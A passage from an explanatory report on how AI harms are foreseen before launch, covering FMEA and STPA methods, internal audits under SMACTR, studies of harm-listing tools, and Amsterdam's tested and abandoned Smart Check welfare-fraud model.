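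With all three scores, the missed smile looks two and a half times as urgent as the children's faces. Without the detection score, the children's faces come first. There is a reasonable case for each formula. Counting detection makes sense because a fault that nobody would notice can go on hurting people for years. But a fault that is easy to detect still has to be looked for, and if no employee ever inspects the booth's storage, the ease of inspecting it does not make the children any safer.

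SMACTR's own risk chart uses only likelihood and severity, so it follows the second version. But the children's faces lead by only two points. If their occurrence score were 3 instead of 4, the product would be 24 and the missed smile would come first again. The chart's three broad ratings partly hide how easily the order changes, because two risks this close would probably get the same rating.

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* shows the same reversal in a simplified FMEA of an AI system in a clinic. An unstable model that makes a faulty prediction scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, which multiply to 240. A clinician who misreads a case because of faulty AI output scores 6, 10 and 2, which multiply to 120. Without detection, the scores are 24 and 60, so the clinician's mistake ranks well ahead.

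A more basic problem is that the scores are ranks rather than quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. An earlier version of the same medical paper, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), has an occurrence scale that runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. The top of the scale is at least 500 times as frequent as the bottom, but the formula treats it as ten times as frequent. Because the formula multiplies the scores, an extra point of severity also counts for more in some rows than in others. In the photo-booth example, it would raise the result for the missed smile by 48 and the result for the children's faces by only 12.

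Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, called the multiplication mathematically flawed for this reason, and also tested how well FMEA works in practice. In 2009, teams at two large teaching hospitals in England each analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. Both teams described the main steps correctly. The researchers compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

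The teams also expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. That difference is weaker evidence against FMEA, because hospital staff probably don't report every mistake. The missing doses are stronger evidence, because experienced people overlooked the most often reported fault in their own daily routine. Shebl and colleagues concluded that teams need information beyond their own experience. For an AI product, this could include complaints about similar products already in use, and SMACTR's Scoping stage includes a search for such complaints.

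Another weakness of FMEA is that it works upwards from individual parts. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that it cannot detect complex ethical failures of a whole system. The hospital software that ranked patients by expected cost is an example, since no part of it was broken. System-theoretic hazard analysis is meant to catch such failures by starting from the interactions between people and technology.

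FMEA can still be useful. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, regard it as a way to start careful thinking, and warn against using the risk priority number as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable scores. The list of failures seems more valuable than the ranking, which is best treated as a rough guide to what to test first.

### Can employees hold their employer to account?

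The most serious objection to SMACTR is that the company audits itself. The auditors depend on the company for their pay and promotion, and they check its products against principles the company wrote. If Company X had left privacy off its list, storing children's faces would have broken none of its principles, and a team that checked only those principles could have approved the booth. The method does not cover how to decide which products need an audit, so a company could examine its photo booths carefully and never audit its riskiest product. The proposal also does not require a company to publish the report.

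Raji and colleagues accept much of this, and acknowledge that internal audits in aviation, food and medicine are one part of a wider system of checks. SMACTR uses tools from those industries, but it cannot provide the regulators that those industries have.

They reply that internal audits complement outside ones. Besides catching faults early, internal auditors leave what the proposal calls a "transparency trail" of documents, which outside auditors could use later. If the makers of the hospital software had kept and shared such documents, a reviewer could have read that the model predicted cost, and why, without first finding a hospital willing to share its patients' records.

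This is a good answer if outsiders can see the audit trail. Much of it could be shared without giving away trade secrets, though companies may say otherwise. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should have no difficulty providing a datasheet, even when they can't release the data. They also think an auditor who can run new cases through a model gets most of the benefit of having its code. An outsider with a model card, a datasheet and black-box access would know less than an employee, but far more than the researchers who tested facial analysis in 2017.

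When a company keeps its audit trail internal, outsiders have to guess what it contains. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the social network's recommendation system from outside, with only part of the code. The auditors listed the places where they could trace the system no further. They compare this list to what SMACTR's Mapping and Artifact Collection stages yield when an auditor can't speak to the engineers or see undisclosed settings.

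A company can also make its auditors more independent without letting outsiders in. Raji and colleagues have auditors present their findings to the leadership and the product team, the people most likely to want a launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends that internal audit report directly to the board, as it usually does in large listed companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks signatories to make the board, or a comparable body, responsible for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks. Reporting to the board protects auditors from pressure by product managers with deadlines. It protects them less when the board itself is eager to launch, and it gives the public no more information.

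### Who has used it

There is little public evidence that any company has run a complete SMACTR audit before launching a product. The original proposal illustrated the audit only with its two invented clients. VentureBeat's 2020 report on the proposal mentioned nothing closer to real use than Google Cloud's model cards for some of its models.

The closest real example comes from medicine, where Liu and colleagues adapted the five stages for hospitals. They set separate tasks for developers, who can change a system, and for users, who can only decide whether and how to use it. Their main illustration is an audit that researchers carried out, before any clinical use, on a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The model was trained on more than 45,000 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022),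 it correctly identified 95.5% of fractures, against 94.5% for the best radiologist in the comparison, and raised fewer false alarms.

A company could have advertised those figures without examining the model's errors. The auditors went through the errors one by one and found that the model had missed an extremely obvious fracture, and that its mistakes clustered in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the radiologist who helped lead the work, said these risks were "only detected via audit". The audit also found that the model caught fewer fractures than expected at the cut-off fixed in advance. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) lists this shortfall among the barriers to clinical use.

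The same audit shows how practitioners adapt FMEA. The auditors scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4 and dropped detection. Hospital staff would have struggled to notice most of the errors during their normal work, so nearly every failure would have had the same detection score, which would not have helped the auditors decide which failures to tackle first.

This is good evidence that the method can find dangerous faults hidden by strong average performance. It is weaker evidence about companies, because the auditors were researchers studying a custom model, with no product launch at stake. A second medical project moved further from the original idea. *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) presents a plan, without results, for applying the five stages to DERM, a skin-cancer tool made by the company Skin Analytics. The tool was already in use at a Birmingham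 hospital trust.

Outside assessors have since taken up parts of SMACTR, which was meant for a company's own employees. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) combines ideas from SMACTR and from the assurance audits of Lam and colleagues into an interview guide, a scale for grading an organisation's practices and a report format, and tries them on real systems. This use by outsiders doesn't show whether companies use SMACTR on themselves.

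Practices resembling individual parts of SMACTR have spread much further than the full process. Deng and colleagues found that several studies report growing use of model cards and datasheets. Early studies rarely found fairness checklists in daily use, but by 2024 data scientists and product managers were adapting them to their own work. Good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. One 2024 study also found companies making internal audits mandatory. Companies didn't necessarily take these practices from SMACTR, since model cards and datasheets existed before the proposal.

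The same review gives reasons to doubt the quality of some of this work. Practitioners say that it is often unclear who should update a document, and that models change faster than the paperwork. Many fear that short deadlines and small budgets will turn the work into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues also found that most tools help people evaluate a model's output but give little support for earlier choices, such as what problem to solve and which data to use. Companies may therefore be best equipped for the later stages of SMACTR and worst equipped for Scoping, where Company X would first have asked whether to build a child-abuse tool at all. Some studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that consider bias when they first define a problem, so this may be improving.

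The lack of published audits doesn't prove that companies never carry them out. *Can AI be Auditable?* points out that after a thorough audit before launch, the company often corrects the faults before anyone outside hears of them. A company that cancelled a product would also have little reason to announce what its auditors had found. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell a company that audits its products well from one that has been lucky.

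## Studies of how well practitioners foresee harm

Experiments can show how well people predict harm even when companies keep their own audits private. Researchers describe a product to participants, ask what could go wrong, and compare the answers of people who used different methods. Most of these studies count the harms people list, and some also ask reviewers how likely or severe the harms are. Whether the harms later happened matters most to the people a product affects, but it is much harder to find out.

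### Counting harms

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool of the same name on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. The tool works inside the program where a developer writes a prompt, the written instruction that makes a language model act as, for example, a translator. It finds news reports of past AI incidents relevant to the planned product. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the product, whom it could affect, and how it could hurt them. The developer can edit these suggestions or add new ones. A lighter version shows fewer suggestions and has no editor.

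Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser could cause. The researchers then randomly gave 14 people Farsight, 14 the lighter version, and 14 a written guide that combined Microsoft's instructions for anticipating harm with an academic list of harm types. Participants used what they had been given to assess software that detects toxic text, then listed the harms of an article summariser without any help. On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than in the first task, those who had used the lighter version listed 3 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

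The participants therefore seem to have learned something from Farsight, but they did the final task only minutes later, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. The researchers tested whether each group's change differed from zero, but not whether the groups differed from one another. Written forms may still be useful despite the guide's poor result. In the classroom study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), student teams filled in one of three well-known assessment forms for an invented video chatbot. The forms helped the students think of harms, though the students also criticised the forms.

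Farsight also changed how participants thought about harm. Before using it, most started from ways the software could malfunction, much as a team does in FMEA. Afterwards, more started from who would use the product and for what, and more considered people who never use it. One participant described moving from "protecting the AI company" to thinking about users. That change may matter more than two or three extra items on a list, since neither the audit of the facial-analysis products nor the audit of the hospital software found a system that had simply stopped working.

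The study provides weaker evidence on whether the harms were good predictions. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters per harm. The average scores did not change significantly with any of the tools. But the raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues concluded that the quality of the harms had stayed the same, but ratings this inconsistent could easily have hidden an improvement or a decline.

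*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to list harms without relying on the developer's imagination. It starts with a short description of a product, such as software that screens job applicants. A language model suggests who might be affected, including people who never use the product, such as an applicant's family. The method then builds a grid with a row for each group and a column for each kind of error. Each cell holds an unfinished story. In one, the reader imagines being a qualified applicant whom the software has rejected and says what harm might follow.

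The researchers gave these stories to 98 crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks, and to GPT-3, an early large language model. The workers and GPT-3 together produced 4,113 answers for five invented products. The researchers judged only 7% of the answers meaningless, mostly because they made no sense in context. The table shows the average number of different kinds of harm each source named for each affected group.

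| Product | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring of workplace messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderation of online posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosis of disease | 8.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

The combined list had an unfair advantage because it drew on twice as many answers. But the two sources also tended to name different kinds of harm. Crowd workers' answers included more legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotyping, while GPT-3's answers included more harm to well-being and unfair decisions about things like jobs and money. Using both probably helps, though the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety of answers rather than their number.

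Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine people with experience in responsible AI (work on the ethics and safety of AI products). The interviewees found harms in the lists that they believed they would have missed, but they warned that the method replaces thinking up harms with reviewing them. Reading everything would mean going through more than 800 answers per product. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the study is weak evidence about the lists that current models would write. Better models would probably write fewer meaningless answers, but a reviewer would still have to decide which of several hundred sensible ones deserve attention.

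### Language models and members of the public as assessors

More recent work has tested whether language models help teams as well as individuals. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Teams worked with or without help from AI to brainstorm the effects of two products, a chatbot companion and software that helps allocate donated kidneys. Some teams followed a structured method, such as tracing chains of consequences from the product, and others started with a blank page.

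AI help improved the quality of the chatbot assessment, on measures such as how plausible and unusual the ideas were, but made little difference for the kidney software. Govers and colleagues suggest that current models may be of limited use where a task needs deep expertise. If they are right, AI help is weakest for the kind of product where a missed harm could kill someone. But the study tested only one product of each kind, so something else about the two products might explain the difference. Participants also used the AI less while thinking up ideas than while sorting them and planning fixes, and preferred to decide for themselves when to consult it.

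Companies can also widen their list of possible harms by asking outsiders. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to play people of different races, genders and political views, and recorded where the agents' everyday choices differed by group. They then asked 500 American adults to compare these cases of bias in pairs and judge which more deserved a review, for a total of 8,010 comparisons. The participants cared about high stakes, but also about small matters that an expert might skip. One objected that the agents' choices about visiting a tent at a fishing tournament made Native Americans look unsociable.

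The participants also accepted some stereotypes because they seemed true. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than agents playing men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant complained that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another found it realistic. A panel drawn from the public can therefore share the assumptions that an assessment should question.

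Members of the public also may not be the people a product would hurt. *ECHO* (2025) asked people to judge how AI bias could harm those in various roles, and acknowledges that the answers are outsiders' perceptions rather than first-hand accounts. Some participants chose violence as a harm in scenarios that contained none. In the AHA! study, only 15% of the crowd workers who answered a question about their own experience said that AI had harmed them. These studies show that outsiders add ideas, but not how well rejected applicants or misdiagnosed patients, whom companies have most reason to consult, would predict harm.

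### System-theoretic process analysis

A team that asks more people about harm may still look at a product one part at a time. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the American engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, starts instead from what people stand to lose and from who controls what. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI and tried it on three systems. One was Dutch software, still in development, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The analysis has four steps:

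1. Losses and hazards. The analysts ask what the people involved value and could lose. For the sepsis software these were a baby's life or health, staff time, a doctor's reputation and patients' privacy. They also list the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to those losses, and keep to the parts of the system that someone can control. One hazard was a model that doesn't perform as well as the hospital requires.
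2. Control structure. They draw a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system, with instructions running down and feedback running up. Data teams control the dataset, and doctors normally control treatment. But if a hospital requires doctors to follow the software's warnings, the software in effect controls the doctors.
3. Unsafe control actions. For each instruction or decision, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. A data team might choose misleading clinical measurements, or the software might give a false alarm.
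4. Causes. They then ask why each unsafe action might happen. A doctor who doesn't understand an alarm might order the wrong test. The model's developers might have no way to tell the people who built the dataset that something is wrong with it.

The analysts turn these causes into safety requirements and repeat the process as the system changes. For AI, Rismani and colleagues added another cause to look for: retraining or a new use can change what a system does faster than its safeguards change.

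STPA can identify how accidents could happen even when nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. As a result, the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A team that asked only how each part could fail might have missed this, because the sensors and the software both behaved as their designs allowed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, shows how analysts would apply STPA to this case. They start with the command to shut down the engines, ask when it would be dangerous, and trace the problem back to the software wrongly registering a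 landing and then to the signal that caused it.

In a less serious example from the handbook, a car-rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as designed, but a ferry's motion triggered it in all the company's cars on board, and they blocked the way off until tow trucks arrived. An analyst drawing the control structure of the hospital software that ranked patients by cost might have noticed that the hospital got no feedback on whether the software had chosen the sickest patients.

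*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) compared FMEA and STPA by applying both to a text-to-image tool for artists. For the stage at which engineers prepare the training data, FMEA identified 22 ways the process could fail, and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also remove new English words or words used by particular social groups, giving artists from those groups worse results. Only STPA revealed that the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late.

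The equal totals are a coincidence, but they show why the number of harms is a poor way to compare methods. A late instruction that results in the product launching without a filter is serious, but it adds only one item to the list. The comparison is only a demonstration, though. The same researcher led both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other, and no author had ten years of experience in safety engineering.

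In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons STPA found every cause of accidents that older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. They say that in some cases analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. Such cases are a good test of foresight, but the claim comes from the people who developed the method, and the handbook doesn't give details of the comparisons.

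The amount of work involved is also open to question. The lead researcher in the image-software study spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, each covering a single stage of the product. For one of the three later cases, software that sets insulin doses, the lead researcher met developers every month for eight months. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to do some of the work. That might save time, but people would still have to check whether the model had correctly identified who controls what inside the company.

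### Did the harms happen?

A list can contain many plausible harms and still miss the one that occurs. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* rated language models' descriptions of harms on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. A well-written prediction that never came true could score highly on all four. The Farsight and AHA! experiments couldn't test whether predictions came true either, because they used sample or invented products that nobody was about to launch.

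Studies that compare predictions made before launch with later events seem to be rare. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes fairly close. It sorts 1,901 AI incidents and the harms that companies name in their public disclosures into the same categories, which can show the kinds of harm companies tend to leave out. It is a weaker test of foresight because it counts disclosures of harms that have already happened as well as those that could happen. Companies also write public disclosures and internal assessments for different readers, so a team may have foreseen a harm that its employer never mentioned in public. Outside AI, Shebl and colleagues made a more direct check by comparing two hospital teams' FMEA lists with reported medication errors, and found that both teams had missed the most common kind of error.

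In a better test, a team would seal its list of predicted harms before launch, and an outside reviewer would compare it with what happened over the next few years. Suppose the team listed 40 harms, ten harms later occurred, and six of those were on the list. The team would have foreseen 60% of the harms that occurred, but only 15% of its predictions would have come true. The first figure probably matters more, because a false warning usually takes up staff time, while a missed harm can injure someone. But a team could raise that figure by listing everything it could think of, so the study would need to report both. The outside reviewer would also need to reject vague entries such as "users may be upset", which would match almost anything.

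Such a study would face at least three difficulties:

- Successful prevention looks like a bad prediction. If a team foresees a harm and fixes the product, the harm never happens. The researchers would have to record which warnings the company acted on.
- Nobody has a complete record of harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and cautions that its results don't represent all AI harms. A team could correctly predict a harm that no journalist ever noticed.
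- The number of incidents depends on how many people use a product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that cases of self-harm linked to chatbots have increased, but that chatbot use has grown faster, so the harm per use has fallen. A team that predicted a rare harm could look right or wrong depending on sales.

Incident records are still useful for finding gaps in what companies test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared 336 public reports about AI agents with a test suite that checks whether agents resist attacks. The reports included failures that involved no attacker, which a suite made up only of attacks can't detect. The paper's authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. A company could compare incident reports with its own harm assessments in the same way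 and update the assessments when it finds a gap.

Without better tests, a long list of harms shows that a team made an effort, but it is weak evidence that the team found the harms that matter. A regulator given such a list would learn more by asking the company which harms surprised it after earlier launches.

### Why companies leave foreseen harms alone

Predicting a harm helps only if someone acts on it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies, most of them large technology firms. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews, but some of these were voluntary, so a team in a hurry could skip them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about developers who believe that responsible AI has nothing to do with their work, and such reviews can miss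 them too.

The interviewees said companies judged product teams by what they launched. One ethics analyst said it was hard to get teams to fix problems because "they just want to launch the product". Some fixes take months or years, and there were no clear rules about which had to come first, so the product team's priorities often determined the order. The reviewers usually worked outside the product teams, which protected them from the pressure to launch, but some had no power to act on what they found. Reviewers were also unsure what standard to apply, and a programme manager worried about being liable for a wrong judgement.

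Time was also short during the assessments. A research manager described having a month to build a dataset meant to make a product fail, which left little time to question the team's own assumptions. Several interviewees said their teams lacked people with relevant experience, and that finding them and explaining the project to them was expensive. After launch, the teams had no rigorous way to learn about harms unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. Reviewers who seldom learn whether their predictions were right will find it hard to improve.

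All 30 people worked on these risks, so they may blame the pressure to launch more than product managers would. But other interview studies had similar findings. Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the 2023 study of ethics workers who relied on personal influence, describes two obstacles besides the focus on launches. Companies reward what they can measure, which puts ethics work at a disadvantage, and frequent reorganisations break up the relationships on which that work depends. Companies can also launch despite a concern raised in time, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released an update to its GPT-4o model after some of its testers had raised concerns.

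Better tools for listing harms would do little to remove these obstacles, and a company might use such tools to replace reviewers instead of helping them. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of new products and features. Human reviewers had previously examined most changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch. According to internal documents NPR obtained, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the conditions it had to meet.

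Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. NPR reported that, according to the documents, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta's division of labour is reasonable in principle. Reviewers freed from checking trivial changes could spend more time on dangerous ones, and the kidney workshops suggest that people are hardest to replace on specialised products. However, deciding which products are low-risk is difficult. The hospital software might well have passed as a routine cost forecast, and a questionnaire relies on answers from the product team, which wants to launch and may not have noticed the danger.

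## Amsterdam's test of a welfare-fraud model before adopting it

Few studies compare predictions of harm with later events, but the city of Amsterdam produced the material for one when it tested Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model for choosing which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. The city began designing the model in 2019, checked it for bias before launch, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then dropped it. It measured the results of the trial and let outsiders see the figures. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is their main account.

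Amsterdam had reason to be careful. Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating the childcare benefits system. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam also had a welfare-fraud model, and officials there said they had never run code to test whether it flagged vulnerable groups too often.

An investigation is a burden even for someone who has done nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be delayed meanwhile. By the city's figures, more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, and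 the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

### What the model looked at

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who first decides whether an application needs investigating. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

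An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators, but the model could not reject anyone. The city explained in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that one employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

Leaving out sensitive inputs was sensible but could not guarantee fairness, as the hospital software that ignored race had shown. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn the habits of the caseworkers who had started them. City staff also admitted that the label they trained it to predict, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation.

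### The bias tests

The city had to decide what a fair model would do. The table gives four measures for the original model, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
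| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It could not have equalised all four. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model that is fair by one measure will usually be unfair by another.

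In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a job. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

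The team then reweighted the training data. It gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among past cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the correlation, in the data used to retrain the model, between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and cases that merited investigation.

On past applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and men remained at a disadvantage. Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for.

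### Advice from experts and from welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, did not. He argued that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each narrower group would be harder to check because it would contain fewer people.

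The city had consulted the people most affected before it ran the first bias test. Its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, included welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan and explained the model's inputs, the bias analysis and how applications would be handled differently. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

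The council objected to the model's design and its aim. "We distrusted it from the start," recalled Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The model used year of birth at the time, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. The team removed age and cut the number of inputs. The council also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through an algorithm to find them was disproportionate. Changing the inputs could not resolve that objection, and the city went ahead.

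The elected city council, a separate body, had even less influence at this stage. Its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

### The live pilot

In a live pilot, an organisation uses a system on real cases for a limited time before deciding whether to adopt it. The 2022 test had also used real applications, but nobody was investigated because of it. In the pilot, a flag could lead to an investigation, so the pilot was already a small-scale deployment. Such a trial can reveal faults that don't show up in past data, but its mistakes affect real people.

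The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications between April and August 2023, though the sources disagree on the exact months. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals.

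The city describes the result more favourably on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. The project page reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because they published the underlying totals. Any comparison with caseworkers is somewhat doubtful, however, because accounts of the test differ. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city with nothing to compare it with.

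The city's caution about the bias result is easier to defend, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean that 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a less likely explanation. In either case, the pilot could not show that the model was fair, which the city needed to know.

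Outsiders could examine all this because Amsterdam gave them unusual access. It released the code and documents after a public records request. European privacy law prevented it from sharing individual cases. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and received the totals. This gave them much more than black-box access, but they had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

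### How a correction can fail on new applicants

Reweighting balances a model's mistakes for the people in the old data. If the next applicants differ from them, the balance can disappear even if the model stays the same.

Here is an invented example. A city has 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants in its past data. Among those who need no investigation, some have several past addresses and others have savings that are hard to document, but nobody has both:

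- 100 Dutch and 200 non-Dutch applicants have several addresses.
- 300 Dutch and 200 non-Dutch applicants have such savings.

The original model wrongly flags 60% of the people with several addresses and nobody else. After reweighting, it relies less on addresses and more on savings, and wrongly flags 20% of people with several addresses and 20% of people whose savings are hard to document. Among the next year's applicants, the numbers of Dutch and non-Dutch people with several addresses are the same as before, but 400 Dutch applicants and only 100 non-Dutch ones have savings that are hard to document.

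| Wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, past applicants | 60 | 120 |
| Reweighted model, past applicants | 80 | 80 |
| Reweighted model, new applicants | 100 | 60 |

The correction was exactly right for the past applicants but reversed the bias among the new ones. Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, but the cause of the reversal there is unknown, and chance may have played a part.

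The excess of investigations is easier to explain, because more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many suspicious cases will tend to overestimate how common they are. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application merited investigation when half of all applications did. If only 7% did, and nothing else differed, the same evidence would mean a chance of about 9%. The city could have flagged fewer people by raising the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the bias.

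*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows how much such disparities can change over a longer period. It analyses about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies, which staff had shortlisted with the help of a commercial search platform. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate correction. Shortlisting rates for everyone had roughly halved, so the process may not have become fairer. Even so, an audit in either year would have been a poor guide to the other. Overall hiring looked equal for men and women, but women did worse in shortlisting for mid-salary and full-time jobs. Amsterdam's pilot likewise covered only a short period, so a good result would not have removed the need to keep checking.

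The city might have found the reversal without putting anyone at risk if it had scored new applications in 2023 without acting on the scores, and had staff check a random sample. This would have taken staff time and shown little about how investigators respond to a flag, but it would have tested the corrected model on new applicants before the model affected them. The researcher Hilde Weerts is more pessimistic about prevention. She says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established once it has occurred.

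### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, had the power to end the project and announced in late November 2023 that he was doing so. The project's staff had wanted more time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, suggested another 12 months of testing and refinement, though he accepted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. De Zwart had advised the city earlier in November to give up the model. The city council endorsed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

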